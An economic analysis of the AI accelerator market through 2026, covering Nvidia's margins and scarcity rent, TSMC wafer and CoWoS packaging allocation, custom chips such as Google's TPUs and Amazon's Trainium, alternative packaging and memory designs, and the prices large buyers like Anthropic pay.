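An example with invented numbers shows how a performance lead raises the price a buyer will pay. Suppose a rival accelerator sells for $15,000, and the power, building and network connections for any accelerator cost another $10,000. If one Nvidia GPU does the work of 1.5 rivals, it replaces $37,500 of spending. The GPU needs its own $10,000 of power, building and network connections, so a buyer would pay up to $27,500 for it. If moving the buyer's software away from CUDA would cost $5,000 per GPU, the limit rises to $32,500.

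Now suppose the shortage ends, and competition brings the rival's price down to its manufacturing cost of $6,000. By the same reasoning, a buyer would pay up to $19,000 for the Nvidia GPU. If that GPU also costs $6,000 to make, Nvidia's profit falls from $26,500 to $13,000. The lost $13,500 was scarcity rent, and the remaining $13,000 is payment for design and software. During the shortage, Nvidia's accounts would have shown only the combined $26,500. Its gross margin would fall only from 82% to 68%, even though its profit per GPU had halved.

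How much CUDA adds to the price of a GPU depends on the size of the order. If moving a company's software off CUDA costs $50 million, that is $5,000 per GPU for a buyer of 10,000 but only $100 for a buyer of 500,000. The largest cloud companies should therefore pay much less per GPU for CUDA than smaller customers do, at least when they run their own software. But Nvidia also sells a lot to other customers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies brought in $60.1 billion of data centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses brought in $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

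### Nvidia's margin before and during the shortage

If scarcity were responsible for most of Nvidia's profit, its margin should have risen when the shortage began and fallen when supply eased.

| Period | Nvidia's gross margin | Supply at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2020–2022 | 62–65% | Before the AI boom |
| Fiscal 2023 (to January 2023) | 57% | Surplus of gaming chips |
| Quarter to October 2023 | 75% (adjusted) | HBM and CoWoS short |
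| Quarter to April 2024 | 78% | CoWoS short |
| Quarter to October 2024 | 74.6% | CoWoS short |
| Quarter to July 2025 | 72.4% | CoWoS easing |
| Quarter to October 2025 | 73.4% | HBM short |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 74.9% | N3 and HBM short |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 75.0% | N3, HBM and CoWoS short |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 74.8% | N3, HBM and CoWoS short |
| Quarter to January 2027 (forecast) | 71–72% | N3, HBM and CoWoS short |

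Nvidia's gross margin rose sharply in 2023. An increase from 65% to 75% means that prices went from about 2.9 times costs to four times, a rise of about 40% relative to costs. Morningstar, an investment research firm, took the 75% as a sign that Nvidia's pricing power on GPUs was intact. But Nvidia's sales had also shifted towards data centre chips, which made up about 40% of its revenue in fiscal 2022 and 80% in the quarter to October 2023. These chips have higher margins than gaming chips, so part of the rise would have happened without any shortage.

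The fall from 78% in early 2024 to 72.4% in mid-2025 looks more like the effect of easing supply. Unfortunately, it also coincided with the launch of Blackwell, whose packages often failed in early production and so cost more to make. Nvidia's margin then recovered during the rest of 2025 as Blackwell production improved, but memory also became scarcer, so that recovery has two explanations as well. (The table leaves out the quarter to April 2025, when a charge for chips that Nvidia could no longer sell to China pushed the margin down to about 60%.)

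From April to October 2026, Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $81.6 billion to $115.8 billion, but its gross margin stayed within 0.2 percentage points. Prices that simply balanced supply and demand would probably have varied more. Kress had earlier promised to hold the margin in the mid-seventies, which suggests that Nvidia was aiming for a particular margin. Hitting a target requires some control over prices, but that control could have come from either the shortage or the quality of the product.

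Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* attributes the margin drop forecast for January 2027 to the sharp rise in memory prices, and S&P Global (2026) reports the same warning from Nvidia's management. A margin of 72.5% instead of 75% would reduce Nvidia's profit by about $17 billion on revenue of about $700 billion in the following fiscal year. Most of that money would go to memory makers. By comparison, a 25% increase in the price of N3 wafers for AI chips would bring TSMC about $10 billion a year.

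None of this shows what would happen to Nvidia's margin if accelerators became plentiful, because at least one important input has been short since the boom began. Nvidia's margins before 2023 are the closest comparison, and they suggest that it could earn more than 60% without an AI shortage, though on a very different mix of products.

### AMD has the same foundry but a lower margin

Like Nvidia's accelerators, AMD's Instinct accelerators come from TSMC and use HBM and CoWoS. If shared capacity alone set accelerator prices, AMD should earn about as much as Nvidia from each unit of scarce input.

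AMD's overall gross margin was 49% in 2024, but most of its sales are processors for PCs and servers. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct accounted for about $7.2 billion of AMD's $34.6 billion revenue in 2025. Memory and packaging costs allow a more direct comparison. That year AMD used roughly $2.5 billion of HBM, about 7% of the $35 billion total, and 55,000 CoWoS wafers at about $12,000 each. Together these cost about $3.1 billion, or 43% of Instinct's revenue. For a B200 selling at $35,000, memory and packaging are about 14% of the price, including losses from failed packages.

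Some of AMD's spending went into accelerators that it hadn't sold or had written off because of export controls. Excluding all of that spending lowers AMD's share to about 28% on Epoch AI's central assumptions, still twice the figure for the B200. If other components are as large a part of AMD's costs as they are across the industry, its gross margin on Instinct in 2025 was between 43% and 63%, compared with about 80% for the B200.

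Shared capacity can't explain this gap. AMD may pay somewhat more for its inputs because it buys less, but a discount for Nvidia would have to be implausibly large to account for the difference. More likely, AMD has to offer more hardware for the money to persuade customers to accept its weaker software and networking. A substantial part of Nvidia's profit therefore seems to come from its advantage in design and software.

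AMD's stock of unsold products is another problem for the strong form of the capacity claim. Its finished goods inventory rose from about $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion during 2025. Epoch AI suspects that Instinct GPUs made up part of the increase, and notes that demand for one model, the MI325X, was weaker than expected. If buyers had treated all accelerators as interchangeable, they would have bought these while Nvidia's were sold out. The evidence isn't conclusive, because AMD doesn't disclose how much of the stock is server processors, and export controls disrupted sales of another Instinct model.

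AMD's lower margin doesn't rule out scarcity rent, however. A general shortage can raise the price of both companies' accelerators, and Nvidia can earn even more because its products are better. Comparing the two margins gives a rough idea of how much Nvidia earns from having better products, but little evidence of how much the shortage raises both companies' prices.

### Does Nvidia hold back output?

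If Nvidia were deliberately ordering fewer accelerators than it could get, capacity would not be what limits supply.

Nvidia says it sells everything it can get made. In August 2026 it forecast revenue growth of about 70% for the next fiscal year and called that figure supply constrained. Rivkin's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA:NASDAQ)* reports Huang saying that demand would be considerably higher without the constraint, and Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Q2 2027 earnings summary* adds that Nvidia expects shortages to last at least until the end of that year. These statements are weak evidence on their own, because a seller benefits when customers believe its product is scarce.

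Nvidia's contracts with its suppliers are better evidence, because Nvidia loses money on them if demand disappoints. Its purchase commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. At the rate of the quarter to October 2026, $390 billion would cover more than three years of production costs. A company that wanted to keep accelerators scarce would have little reason to commit to buying so much. Some of these orders may take capacity away from rivals instead of adding to the total, but they still point to Nvidia producing more.

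The clearest case of finished accelerators being kept off the market is Nvidia's stock of H200s at the end of 2025, which was probably due to export controls. But we can't tell from Nvidia's current orders whether it and its suppliers were too cautious about building capacity several years ago.

Another, simpler reason to doubt that Nvidia is restricting output is that buyers are still queuing at the current price. A seller restricts output to raise its price, but a seller with a queue can raise its price without losing sales. The queue therefore suggests that Nvidia, like TSMC, charges less than buyers would pay, and that its customers keep some of the scarcity rent.

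## Do custom chips escape the shortage?

Custom chips mostly don't escape the shortage, because Google's and Amazon's accelerators need advanced wafers, HBM and advanced packaging just as Nvidia's Rubin does. On TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, Wei said of the different kinds of AI chip that "all of them are in TSMC", and that the company was allocating wafers to "balance the CPU, GPU, XPU's ratio" (XPU here means a custom accelerator).

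In May, Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain*, an analysis for Morgan Stanley, estimated what each design would need that year.

| Accelerator | Compute dies | HBM per package | Forecast output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | two on N3 | 288 GB (HBM4) | 2.1 million |
| Google TPU v7 | two on N3 | 192 GB (HBM3E) | 2.3 million |
| Google TPU v8, two versions | two on N3 | 216 or 288 GB (HBM3E) | 1.8 million |
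| Amazon Trainium3 | two on N3 | 144 GB (HBM3E) | 1.7 million |
| AMD MI400 | eight on N2 | 432 GB (HBM4) | 0.65 million |

AMD is only a partial exception, because other parts of the MI400 stay on N3 and N2 is short as well.

On these estimates, Google's TPUs need about 284,000 N3 wafers in 2026 and Nvidia's Rubin GPUs only 165,000, because most of the GPUs Nvidia ships that year are still Blackwells. But the estimates count only compute dies, and Nvidia also uses N3 for host processors and network chips. Nvidia's lead is clearer in memory. It uses about 61% of the HBM, compared with 22% for TPUs, 8% for AMD and 6% for Trainium3.

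The designs use different kinds of CoWoS. According to Chan and colleagues, Nvidia's newest GPUs use CoWoS-L, most of Broadcom's chips use CoWoS-S, and Amazon's use CoWoS-R, which has layers of wiring in place of the silicon interposer. TechNews' *Google TPU 傳放棄台積電 CoWoS 轉向英特爾 EMIB-T，以分散風險與降低成本* (2026) instead puts TPU v7 and v8 on CoWoS-L, which would make them compete directly with Nvidia for the version it needs most. Either way, TSMC decides which version to expand, and Morgan Stanley expects it to double its CoWoS-L capacity during 2026 and leave CoWoS-S unchanged.

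### Who gets the packaging

Analysts have better estimates of each customer's share of packaging than of its share of N3 wafers. The table gives Morgan Stanley's figures in thousands of CoWoS wafers, including work that TSMC's customers send to other packaging companies.

| Customer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 53 (45%) | 200 (54%) | 425 (62%) | 875 (59%) |
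| Broadcom, mostly for TPUs in 2026 | 23 (20%) | 68 (18%) | 85 (12%) | 290 (20%) |
| AMD | 7 (6%) | 40 (11%) | 60 (9%) | 130 (9%) |
| Amazon, through Annapurna and Alchip | 9 (8%) | 16 (4%) | 65 (9%) | 88 (6%) |
| All customers | 117 | 370 | 690 | 1,479 |

Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, cites a similar estimate from the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES that Nvidia had booked 800,000–850,000 wafers for 2026, more than half of the total.

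Nvidia gets 57% of the packaging capacity added in 2026 and Broadcom 26%. Broadcom starts from a much smaller base, so its packaging more than triples while Nvidia's doubles. Google is also getting a second supply of TPUs from the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, to which TSMC gave more packaging than Morgan Stanley had expected. Amazon's packaging grows by only about a third. But by September, according to supply-chain sources cited by Chen, Amazon had sent more chip designs to TSMC for production and received more N3 capacity, although Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced lines.

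Morgan Stanley forecasts that CoWoS packaging for Nvidia's GPUs will grow 40% to 910,000 wafers in 2027 while total demand almost doubles to 2.7 million, according to the Chinese site Kuai Keji. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* reports that AMD could need 530,000 wafers, or about 20% of the total. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) attributes the shift toward AMD to demand for processors that run AI agents. AMD's new server processors also use CoWoS and compete with accelerators for packaging, so the 530,000 wafers would not mean a fourfold increase in AMD's accelerators.

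Forecasts this far ahead have a poor record. In June 2025 DIGITIMES expected TSMC to reach 88,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026 and thought a shortage that year was fairly unlikely. By March 2026 TSMC had raised its target to 125,000 a month, according to Zeng, and packaging was still in short supply.

### Does booking ahead shut rivals out?

TSMC plans new capacity years in advance, so customers that commit early can have capacity built for them, while those that decide late must wait or hope that someone else cancels. Nvidia secured its allocation early and Google was slow to react, according to 2ooks' *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), a summary of an interview with SemiAnalysis' chief executive Dylan Patel. James (2026) reports in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* that by June 2026 TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines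 had no space left until 2028.

Large buyers of computing can help a chip designer commit to wafer orders early. Chan and colleagues report that Amazon has over $225 billion in revenue commitments from Trainium customers, and that customers are already reserving Trainium4. A start-up without such contracts would take a much bigger risk by ordering the same number of wafers.

In the short run, the capacity Nvidia books at TSMC is unavailable to its rivals. Nvidia also books much of the overflow capacity at other packaging companies. Chan and colleagues expect those companies to process roughly 275,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, including 165,000 for Nvidia, so a rival that can't get space at TSMC may find that Nvidia has already booked much of the capacity elsewhere.

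This need not raise the general price of computing. If Nvidia uses all 40 wafers, and a rival would have produced the same amount of computing power from them, total supply is unchanged. Prices would rise if Nvidia left some of the wafers unused. Buyers who specifically want TPUs could also pay more if reservations prevented Google from making enough of them.

There is little sign that Nvidia has shut out its largest rivals. Broadcom's packaging is growing faster than Nvidia's in 2026, and Google is getting more N3 wafers for accelerators. Nvidia also seems to use the capacity it books, except for what went into H200s that export controls probably held back. But these facts don't show how many accelerators Google would have made if Nvidia had ordered less. They also don't establish Nvidia's motive, because a company that simply expected to sell everything would place the same orders.

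Smaller designers have more reason to worry. In Morgan Stanley's figures, customers too small to list separately got 20,000 CoWoS wafers in 2023 and get 15,000 in 2026, so their share falls from 17% to 1% as the total grows more than twelvefold. Weak demand for their chips could explain part of the fall, and some may now buy through a larger design partner. When an analyst asked Wei in July about TSMC's reliance on a few big customers, he said he wasn't concerned and pointed to many new players in the AI industry. MediaTek has the largest packaging allocation of the newcomers so far, and its accelerator is a Google TPU.

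### Why a wafer seems to make so few Rubins

These designs compete for N3 wafers, so it matters how many accelerators of each design a wafer can yield. Chiam and colleagues estimate that 5% of the 437,000 N3 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 would be enough for about 0.1 million more Rubins or 0.3 million more TPU v7s. That is about five Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer, and the Rubin figure seems far too low. A Rubin has two compute dies of about 850 mm², and the formula for dies per wafer gives 60 dies of that size, enough for 30 Rubins if every die works.

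Rounding explains a little of the difference. A figure of "0.1 million" could mean 50,000 to 150,000, which works out to between two and seven Rubins per wafer. The earlier figure from the same article, 0.7 million Rubins from 25% of the smartphone wafers, narrows the range to between six and seven.

Low yield can't plausibly explain the rest. A wafer would make 6.4 Rubins only if about 21% of its compute dies worked, well below the 50–85% that Epoch AI considers typical. Chan and colleagues' estimates imply about 12.6 Rubins per wafer, nearly twice as many. The two firms' estimates for TPU v7 are much closer, at 13.7 and 15.3 per wafer.

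More likely, SemiAnalysis counts all the N3 silicon in a Rubin system, including the host processors, the network switches and the signal processors in optical cables. Dylan Patel's estimate for a whole data centre is consistent with this. According to the financial site Longport, he calculated that one gigawatt of Rubin computing needs about 55,000 N3 wafers. AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin* gives each Rubin a power limit of 1.8–2.3 kW. Assuming the rest of the data centre uses half as much power again, one gigawatt can run 290,000–370,000 Rubins, or five to seven per N3 wafer.

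Patel runs SemiAnalysis, so this supports the explanation of how the firm counts wafers but isn't independent evidence that the count is right. A comparison with Morgan Stanley's figures gives the explanation some further support. The earlier estimate based on SemiAnalysis' forecast puts AI's use of N3 wafers at about 1.1 million in 2026, while Morgan Stanley's figures for accelerator compute dies add up to about 545,000. Host processors and network chips could account for much of the difference, although the two firms also assume different volumes and yields.

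The figure of five Rubins per wafer is therefore a poor basis for comparing GPUs with TPUs. A more reasonable figure is about 13 per wafer when counting only the GPU, or about six when including its share of the other N3 chips. The TPU figure may leave out comparable chips in Google's data centres.

### Computing per wafer and per gigabyte

The number of accelerators per wafer still doesn't measure computing power, because one Rubin can do much more computation than one TPU v7. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all publish peak speeds for arithmetic with 8-bit numbers (FP8), which allows a comparison at the same precision. Wccftech gives 1.2 exaFLOPS for a Rubin rack, or about 16.7 petaFLOPS (million billion operations per second) for each of its 72 GPUs. Google lists 4.6 petaFLOPS for TPU v7, and Amazon lists 2.5 for Trainium3.

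The table combines those speeds with Morgan Stanley's estimates of how many accelerators each wafer makes.

| | Rubin | TPU v7 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators per N3 wafer, compute dies only | 12.6 | 15.3 | 18.7 |
| Accelerators per CoWoS wafer | 8 | 16 | 17 |
| Peak petaFLOPS per accelerator (FP8) | 16.7 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Peak petaFLOPS per N3 wafer | 210 | 70 | 47 |
| Peak petaFLOPS per CoWoS wafer | 133 | 74 | 43 |
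| Peak petaFLOPS per 100 GB of HBM | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

By this measure, Rubin provides three times as much computing per N3 wafer as TPU v7, and about 4.5 times as much as Trainium3. When packaging rather than N3 wafers is the scarce input, Rubin's advantage over TPU v7 shrinks to 1.8 times, because only eight of its very large packages fit on a CoWoS wafer.

The yields behind these figures are uncertain. Chan and colleagues list TPU v7 and Trainium3 as having the same number of compute dies of the same size, yet their figures imply that about 41% of the TPU dies and 50% of the Trainium dies are usable. With equal yields, Trainium3 would fall further behind. The comparison also reflects differences in timing as well as design, since TPU v7 was already in production in 2025. TPU v8 would be a fairer match for Rubin.

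The choice of precision can change the result far more. According to SemiAnalysis, a Rubin's peak is 16.7 petaFLOPS in FP8 but 33.3 in FP4, which uses 4-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises 50 petaFLOPS in FP4 for running trained models. Comparing that 50 with Google's FP8 figure would make one Rubin seem equal to eleven TPUs, but the ratio is less than four when both are measured in FP8.

Peak speeds also overstate useful work. *WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model first processes the prompt, mostly by multiplying large matrices, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. It then produces its answer one token at a time, and has to read its parameters from memory again for each token. In this second phase, memory speed usually matters more than arithmetic speed. Rubin's memory supplies 22 terabytes per second, according to Hashrate Index, compared with about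 7.4 for TPU v7 in Google's specification. Per N3 wafer, Rubin's memory speed is about 2.5 times that of TPU v7.

Software also affects how much computing each wafer provides, because Google writes many of the models that run on its TPUs and can tune them for the chip. If, hypothetically, TPU v7 achieved 50% of its peak speed and Rubin 30%, Rubin's threefold advantage per wafer would shrink to 1.8 times. With SemiAnalysis' wafer counts, which probably include Rubin's host processors and network chips, Rubin's advantage at peak speed is 1.7 times. With both adjustments, the two designs would get almost the same computing from a wafer.

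The evidence is consistent with anything from rough equality to a large advantage for Rubin, so it gives little reason to think that current custom chips provide more computing per wafer than Nvidia's do. If Rubin's advantage is large, moving wafers from GPUs to TPUs reduces the total supply of computing and tends to raise its price, even if each TPU costs Google less than a GPU would.

Comparing HBM use leads to much the same conclusion. Rubin gets 2.4 times as much peak computing as TPU v7 from each gigabyte of HBM. But Rubin uses HBM4, which may take about a third more wafer capacity per bit than the HBM3E in TPU v7. That would reduce Rubin's advantage to about 1.8 times. A chip with more memory per unit of computing may also be better at producing answers, so the extra memory isn't necessarily wasted.

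### Packaging without CoWoS

Designers have found ways to avoid some of the scarce inputs. The largest planned change is Google's use of Intel's EMIB, the rival packaging process that Wei welcomed in July. EMIB replaces one large interposer with small silicon bridges, placed inside the board underneath the package only where two dies need a connection.

EMIB's small bridges can use much less silicon than a large interposer. In *SemiAnalysis：谷歌下一代TPU将采用英特尔EMIB-T封装*, 龙 reports that SemiAnalysis compares cutting large interposers from a round wafer to cutting big squares from a circle of dough, which leaves a lot of waste around the edge. Small bridges pack together much more tightly. A single silicon interposer also can't exceed about 3.3 times the area that a lithography machine exposes at once, whereas EMIB has no such limit. TSMC can already make larger packages with CoWoS-L, though, so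 size alone may not give Intel a lasting advantage.

Google's next TPU, codenamed Humufish, uses a newer version of EMIB called EMIB-T. In ordinary EMIB, power has to go around the bridges. EMIB-T sends it straight up through them, which helps power faster HBM but makes the bridges harder to manufacture in large numbers. SemiAnalysis warns that Intel still has to show it can reach good yields. If it can't, Google would have to go back to CoWoS and find capacity there on short notice.

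Shilov (2026) described Google's choice of EMIB only as reported in July (*Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*), but Liu (2026) called it confirmed by late August (*Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification*). Chiam and colleagues say that Amazon is also adopting EMIB for Trainium, though to a different degree. Volumes are still small. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) reported in December that Intel had begun making its first batches of a large EMIB-T package and had validated HBM from all three memory makers for it.

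James reports that Google has booked Intel to package more than three million TPUs in 2028. If these TPUs are about as large as the two versions of TPU v8, packaging them with CoWoS instead would take 150,000–250,000 wafers. That is 10–17% of the CoWoS wafers that Morgan Stanley expects all customers to use in 2026, so the deal could free a useful amount of packaging capacity for Nvidia and others. It would not increase the supply of HBM or TSMC wafers.

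AMD has a similar technique, the Elevated Fanout Bridge, which it used for its MI250X accelerator in 2021. It puts the bridge on top of an ordinary package substrate, the layered board that connects the chip to the rest of the server. The technique needs no wafer-sized interposer, so outside packaging companies can do the work on equipment they already have. AMD is now preparing to use it more widely while still using CoWoS, according to Borecraft's *AMD scales bridge packaging to route around TSMC’s CoWoS bottleneck*, an AI-assisted summary of company announcements and trade reports.

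Substrates are short as well. Borecraft reports that three Taiwanese suppliers have sold out, with orders reaching into 2028 and 2029. AMD has committed $10 billion over three years to manufacturing in Taiwan, partly to expand substrate and packaging supply. AMD hasn't said how many accelerators will use the bridge. The substrate shortage could also affect EMIB, because it builds its bridges into the substrate and Intel's new package measures about 12 cm on each side.

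### Wafers from Samsung

Unlike using EMIB or AMD's bridge, moving to Samsung lets a designer avoid the queue for TSMC's wafers. But the designer gives up TSMC's better-established process and has to redesign the chip. Chiam and colleagues report that Tesla is limiting this risk by preparing its AI5 and AI6 chips for both foundries. That protects Tesla if one foundry has trouble, but Tesla has to pay for two versions of each design.

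If all of the money in Tesla's $16.5 billion agreement with Samsung bought wafers at $20,000 each, the price assumed earlier for N3, Tesla would get 825,000 wafers over the life of the agreement. That is a rough upper limit, and TSMC will probably make more than twice as many N3 wafers in 2026 alone. Many of Tesla's chips will presumably go into cars and robots, so only some of the Samsung wafers will add to the supply of data centre accelerators.

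The other Samsung-made accelerator is Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, which avoids HBM as well.

### Accelerators without HBM

The Groq 3 LPU keeps its data in SRAM, a fast kind of memory on the processor die. Hashrate Index puts its memory bandwidth at about 80 terabytes per second, nearly four times Rubin's. Because it uses no HBM, it also has much less need for CoWoS-type packaging. But each chip holds only about 500 MB, so matching the capacity of one Rubin would take 576 chips. Even a model with 100 GB of parameters would need 200 chips just to store them, with no room left for users' data.

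This trade-off suits companies that will pay for very fast answers. It is a poor way to replace GPUs in general, because SRAM takes up far more processor silicon per gigabyte than HBM does. A designer would avoid the memory shortage but need many more logic wafers, although getting them from Samsung would at least avoid TSMC's queue.

Cerebras, an American company, makes a single processor from an entire wafer. Its WSE-2 has 850,000 small cores and 40 GB of memory on the silicon. He et al. wrote software for the WSE-2 and compared the chip with Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes on the same 7 nm process. The WSE-2 was 606 times as fast at multiplying a matrix by a vector, the main operation in producing tokens. When running a complete language model, it produced tokens nearly 40 times as fast, and the A100 used 1.7 times as much energy per token.

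A wafer-sized processor should be much faster than one GPU. In the earlier yield example, a wafer supplied about 44 working dies of 800 mm², about the size of a large GPU. Forty-four such GPUs, each with its own copy of a small model, would together produce tokens about as fast as the WSE-2. They could also answer many users at once, which would raise total output further. He and colleagues' results show a large gain in how quickly one user gets an answer, but no clear gain in computing per wafer. During a shortage, the main benefit of the WSE-2 is that it needs no HBM.

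The WSE-2 is also difficult to program. Each core has very little memory, and reaching data on the far side of the wafer can take up to 1,000 times as long as reading it locally. Software by He and colleagues ran 100–200 times faster than an existing system designed for chips with many separate memories. They tested only some of the layers of models with around 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, such a model takes about 140 GB, more than three times the WSE-2's memory.

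Nvidia has announced a less extreme design, the Rubin CPX, for processing prompts. It uses 128 GB of GDDR7, the memory used in gaming graphics cards. According to SemiAnalysis, it has 60% of Rubin's FP4 computing speed but only about a tenth of the memory bandwidth. This is a sensible compromise because processing prompts depends more on computing speed than on bandwidth, but another chip still has to generate the answer. GDDR7 is also a type of DRAM, so the Rubin CPX doesn't escape the wider memory shortage.

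Production volumes for these alternatives are hard to establish. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* doesn't track Groq or Tesla, and Morgan Stanley's estimates start from CoWoS capacity, so they miss chips that don't use it. Google and Amazon, by contrast, are expected to get almost six million accelerators in 2026, all of which use HBM and have compute dies made on TSMC's N3 process.

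## Have rival designs lowered what buyers pay?

Rival designs have made computing cheaper for a few very large buyers, above all Google and Anthropic. There is much less evidence that they have lowered prices for everyone else. Nvidia and AMD have also given large customers shares, investments and loan guarantees, whose value is hard to measure. The best-known figure is a 30% saving that OpenAI supposedly made on its Nvidia GPUs because it could switch to TPUs. That figure probably comes from counting a planned investment by Nvidia as a discount.

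### Bargaining when supply is fixed

Suppose an AI company expects to earn $60,000 from an Nvidia GPU, after running costs, and no other accelerator can do the work. Nvidia could charge almost $60,000. If a TPU can do the same work for $40,000, the company will not pay more than $40,000 for the GPU. The most Nvidia can charge this buyer has fallen by a third, even though the factories make no more chips than before.

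During a shortage, however, Nvidia can also refuse a deal. If another customer would pay $55,000 for the same GPU, Nvidia has no reason to accept $40,000 from an AI company unless that company offers more than a single sale. A large company can commit to orders years ahead, which makes it safer for Nvidia to book wafers and memory. Its engineers may improve software that other Nvidia customers use. If the company moves to TPUs, it may not come back when GPUs are plentiful.

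Few companies can make this threat credibly. TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on Google's TPU going external* (2025), a summary of an interview with the head of SemiAnalysis, puts the outside market for TPUs at roughly ten sophisticated customers. Google's racks are about three times the usual width and need special cooling, so some buyers would need new buildings. A model may also suit one chip better than another. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek designed its model for Nvidia's Hopper chips and that the model runs poorly on TPUs. Anthropic is better placed because it trains and runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and employs many former Google engineers.

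### TPU v7 against Blackwell

In November 2025 Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, compared what Google's chip and Nvidia's Blackwell systems cost per hour to own and run. They then worked out the cost of useful computing:

$$c = \frac{h}{F \times u}$$

Here h is the hourly cost, F is the peak speed and u is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chip reaches in real work. They assumed 30% utilisation for Nvidia's GB300 in training and thought a skilled team could get 40% from a TPU. The last row of the table, which follows from their break-even figures, uses 30% utilisation for both chips.

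| TPU v7 compared with Nvidia | For Google | For Anthropic, renting from Google |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly cost against GB200 | 44% lower | up to 30% lower |
| Hourly cost against GB300 | – | up to 41% lower |
| TPU utilisation needed to match GB300 | 15% | 19% |
| Saving on useful computing, TPU at 40% | 62% | 52% |
| Saving on useful computing, TPU at 30% | 50% | 37% |

So a good part of the 52% saving comes from the assumption that Anthropic uses its chips better than a typical Nvidia customer does. The hourly costs are more reliable. According to TBPN Digest, SemiAnalysis calculated them from the prices of parts and was reasonably confident in them, but considered actual performance very uncertain.

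*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, September 2026) measured the cost of running Qwen3.5, an open model, with 8-bit numbers on three chips. When each user received 100 tokens per second, a million tokens cost $0.181 on TPU v7, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on its B300. At 20 tokens per second per user, the TPU produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200.

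At that slower setting, the TPU was only 5% faster than the B200, so its hourly cost must have been about 30% lower, or roughly $1.21 against $1.73. Almost all of the advantage came from price. The two chips carry the same amount of HBM, the most expensive part of a B200, so they probably cost similar amounts to make. Buyers who choose the TPU seem to save mainly by avoiding Nvidia's margin.

Nvidia's GPUs still lead in some comparisons. They stay ahead when they use 4-bit numbers, which TPU v7 doesn't support directly, although 4-bit numbers reduce quality somewhat. A GB300 system that processed prompts and generated answers on separate chips also gave about 30% more performance per dollar, at medium response times, than a TPU system that didn't. Newer chips could change the ranking. In late 2025 Patel expected Rubin to be substantially better than TPU v8, but Ibarra and colleagues now expect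 one version of TPU v8 to compete with Rubin.

### What the design partner takes

Google pays Broadcom a margin too. Patel and colleagues call it "hefty" but well below Nvidia's, without giving a figure. They add that Nvidia earns its margin on the whole system, including host processors, switches, memory and cables. The table shows how much the margin matters for an accelerator that costs $6,000 to make, close to Epoch AI's estimate for a B200.

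| Seller's gross margin | Price of the accelerator |
|---|---|
| 40% | $10,000 |
| 50% | $12,000 |
| 60% | $15,000 |
| 75% | $24,000 |

A design partner can also charge a margin on memory it buys and passes on. According to TBPN Digest, Broadcom does this and MediaTek, Google's other TPU partner, doesn't. If $2,900 of the $6,000 is HBM, a partner with a 50% margin on everything charges $12,000. A partner that passes on the HBM at cost and takes the same margin on the rest charges $9,100, or 24% less. The risk for Google is that MediaTek is weaker at networking.

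Nvidia's price already covers its research and software, but a cloud company with its own chip has to pay for these separately. Suppose they cost $2 billion per generation, an invented figure, and each $12,000 custom chip replaces a $24,000 Nvidia GPU. The $2 billion adds $1,000 per chip if the company uses two million chips, but $40,000 per chip, more than the price of the GPU, if it uses 50,000. Since each custom chip saves $12,000, the company needs about 167,000 of them to break even. If the custom chip does only half the GPU's work, the company has to buy two for the price of one GPU and never recovers the $2 billion.

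Google makes TPUs in the millions, so its fixed cost per chip is probably low. Other companies may not get theirs as low. Patel and colleagues describe Microsoft's custom chip programme as struggling, which leaves Microsoft renting out other companies' hardware for modest returns. Software is easier to share once it exists. Ibarra and colleagues report that preparing TPUs for the first open model took hundreds of engineering hours. That work is trivial next to an order worth billions, but it built on more than a decade of Google's own work.

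AMD is making Meta a variant of its MI450 accelerator from existing building blocks, which is cheaper than designing a complete chip. Finance chief Jean Hu told analysts that the variant needed no additional tape-out, the costly step of sending a finished design to the foundry (AMD, 2026). Meta gets a chip tuned to its own work but still depends on AMD.

### Anthropic's purchases and Google's other customers

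Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic is buying 400,000 TPU v7s from Broadcom in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 each. A Blackwell GPU costs about $56,000 on the same basis, using the earlier estimate of $4 million for a rack of 72. The TPU's peak speed is only about 10% lower than a GB200's.

Anthropic is renting another 600,000 TPUs from Google for an estimated $42 billion, or $70,000 each. SemiAnalysis estimates the rate at $1.60 an hour per TPU, so $70,000 covers about five years. Other customers will probably pay more. Patel and colleagues put Anthropic's price at the low end of those they have heard, and expected Google to favour a customer that orders so much and helps improve the product. Google is also a shareholder in Anthropic.

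Amazon has a similar arrangement with Anthropic, which has committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud and Trainium chips, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to inter.capital. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Amazon is investing $5 billion in Anthropic and may add $20 billion. A ten-year total for cloud services doesn't show the price of a Trainium chip, so the deal is poor evidence of a discount.

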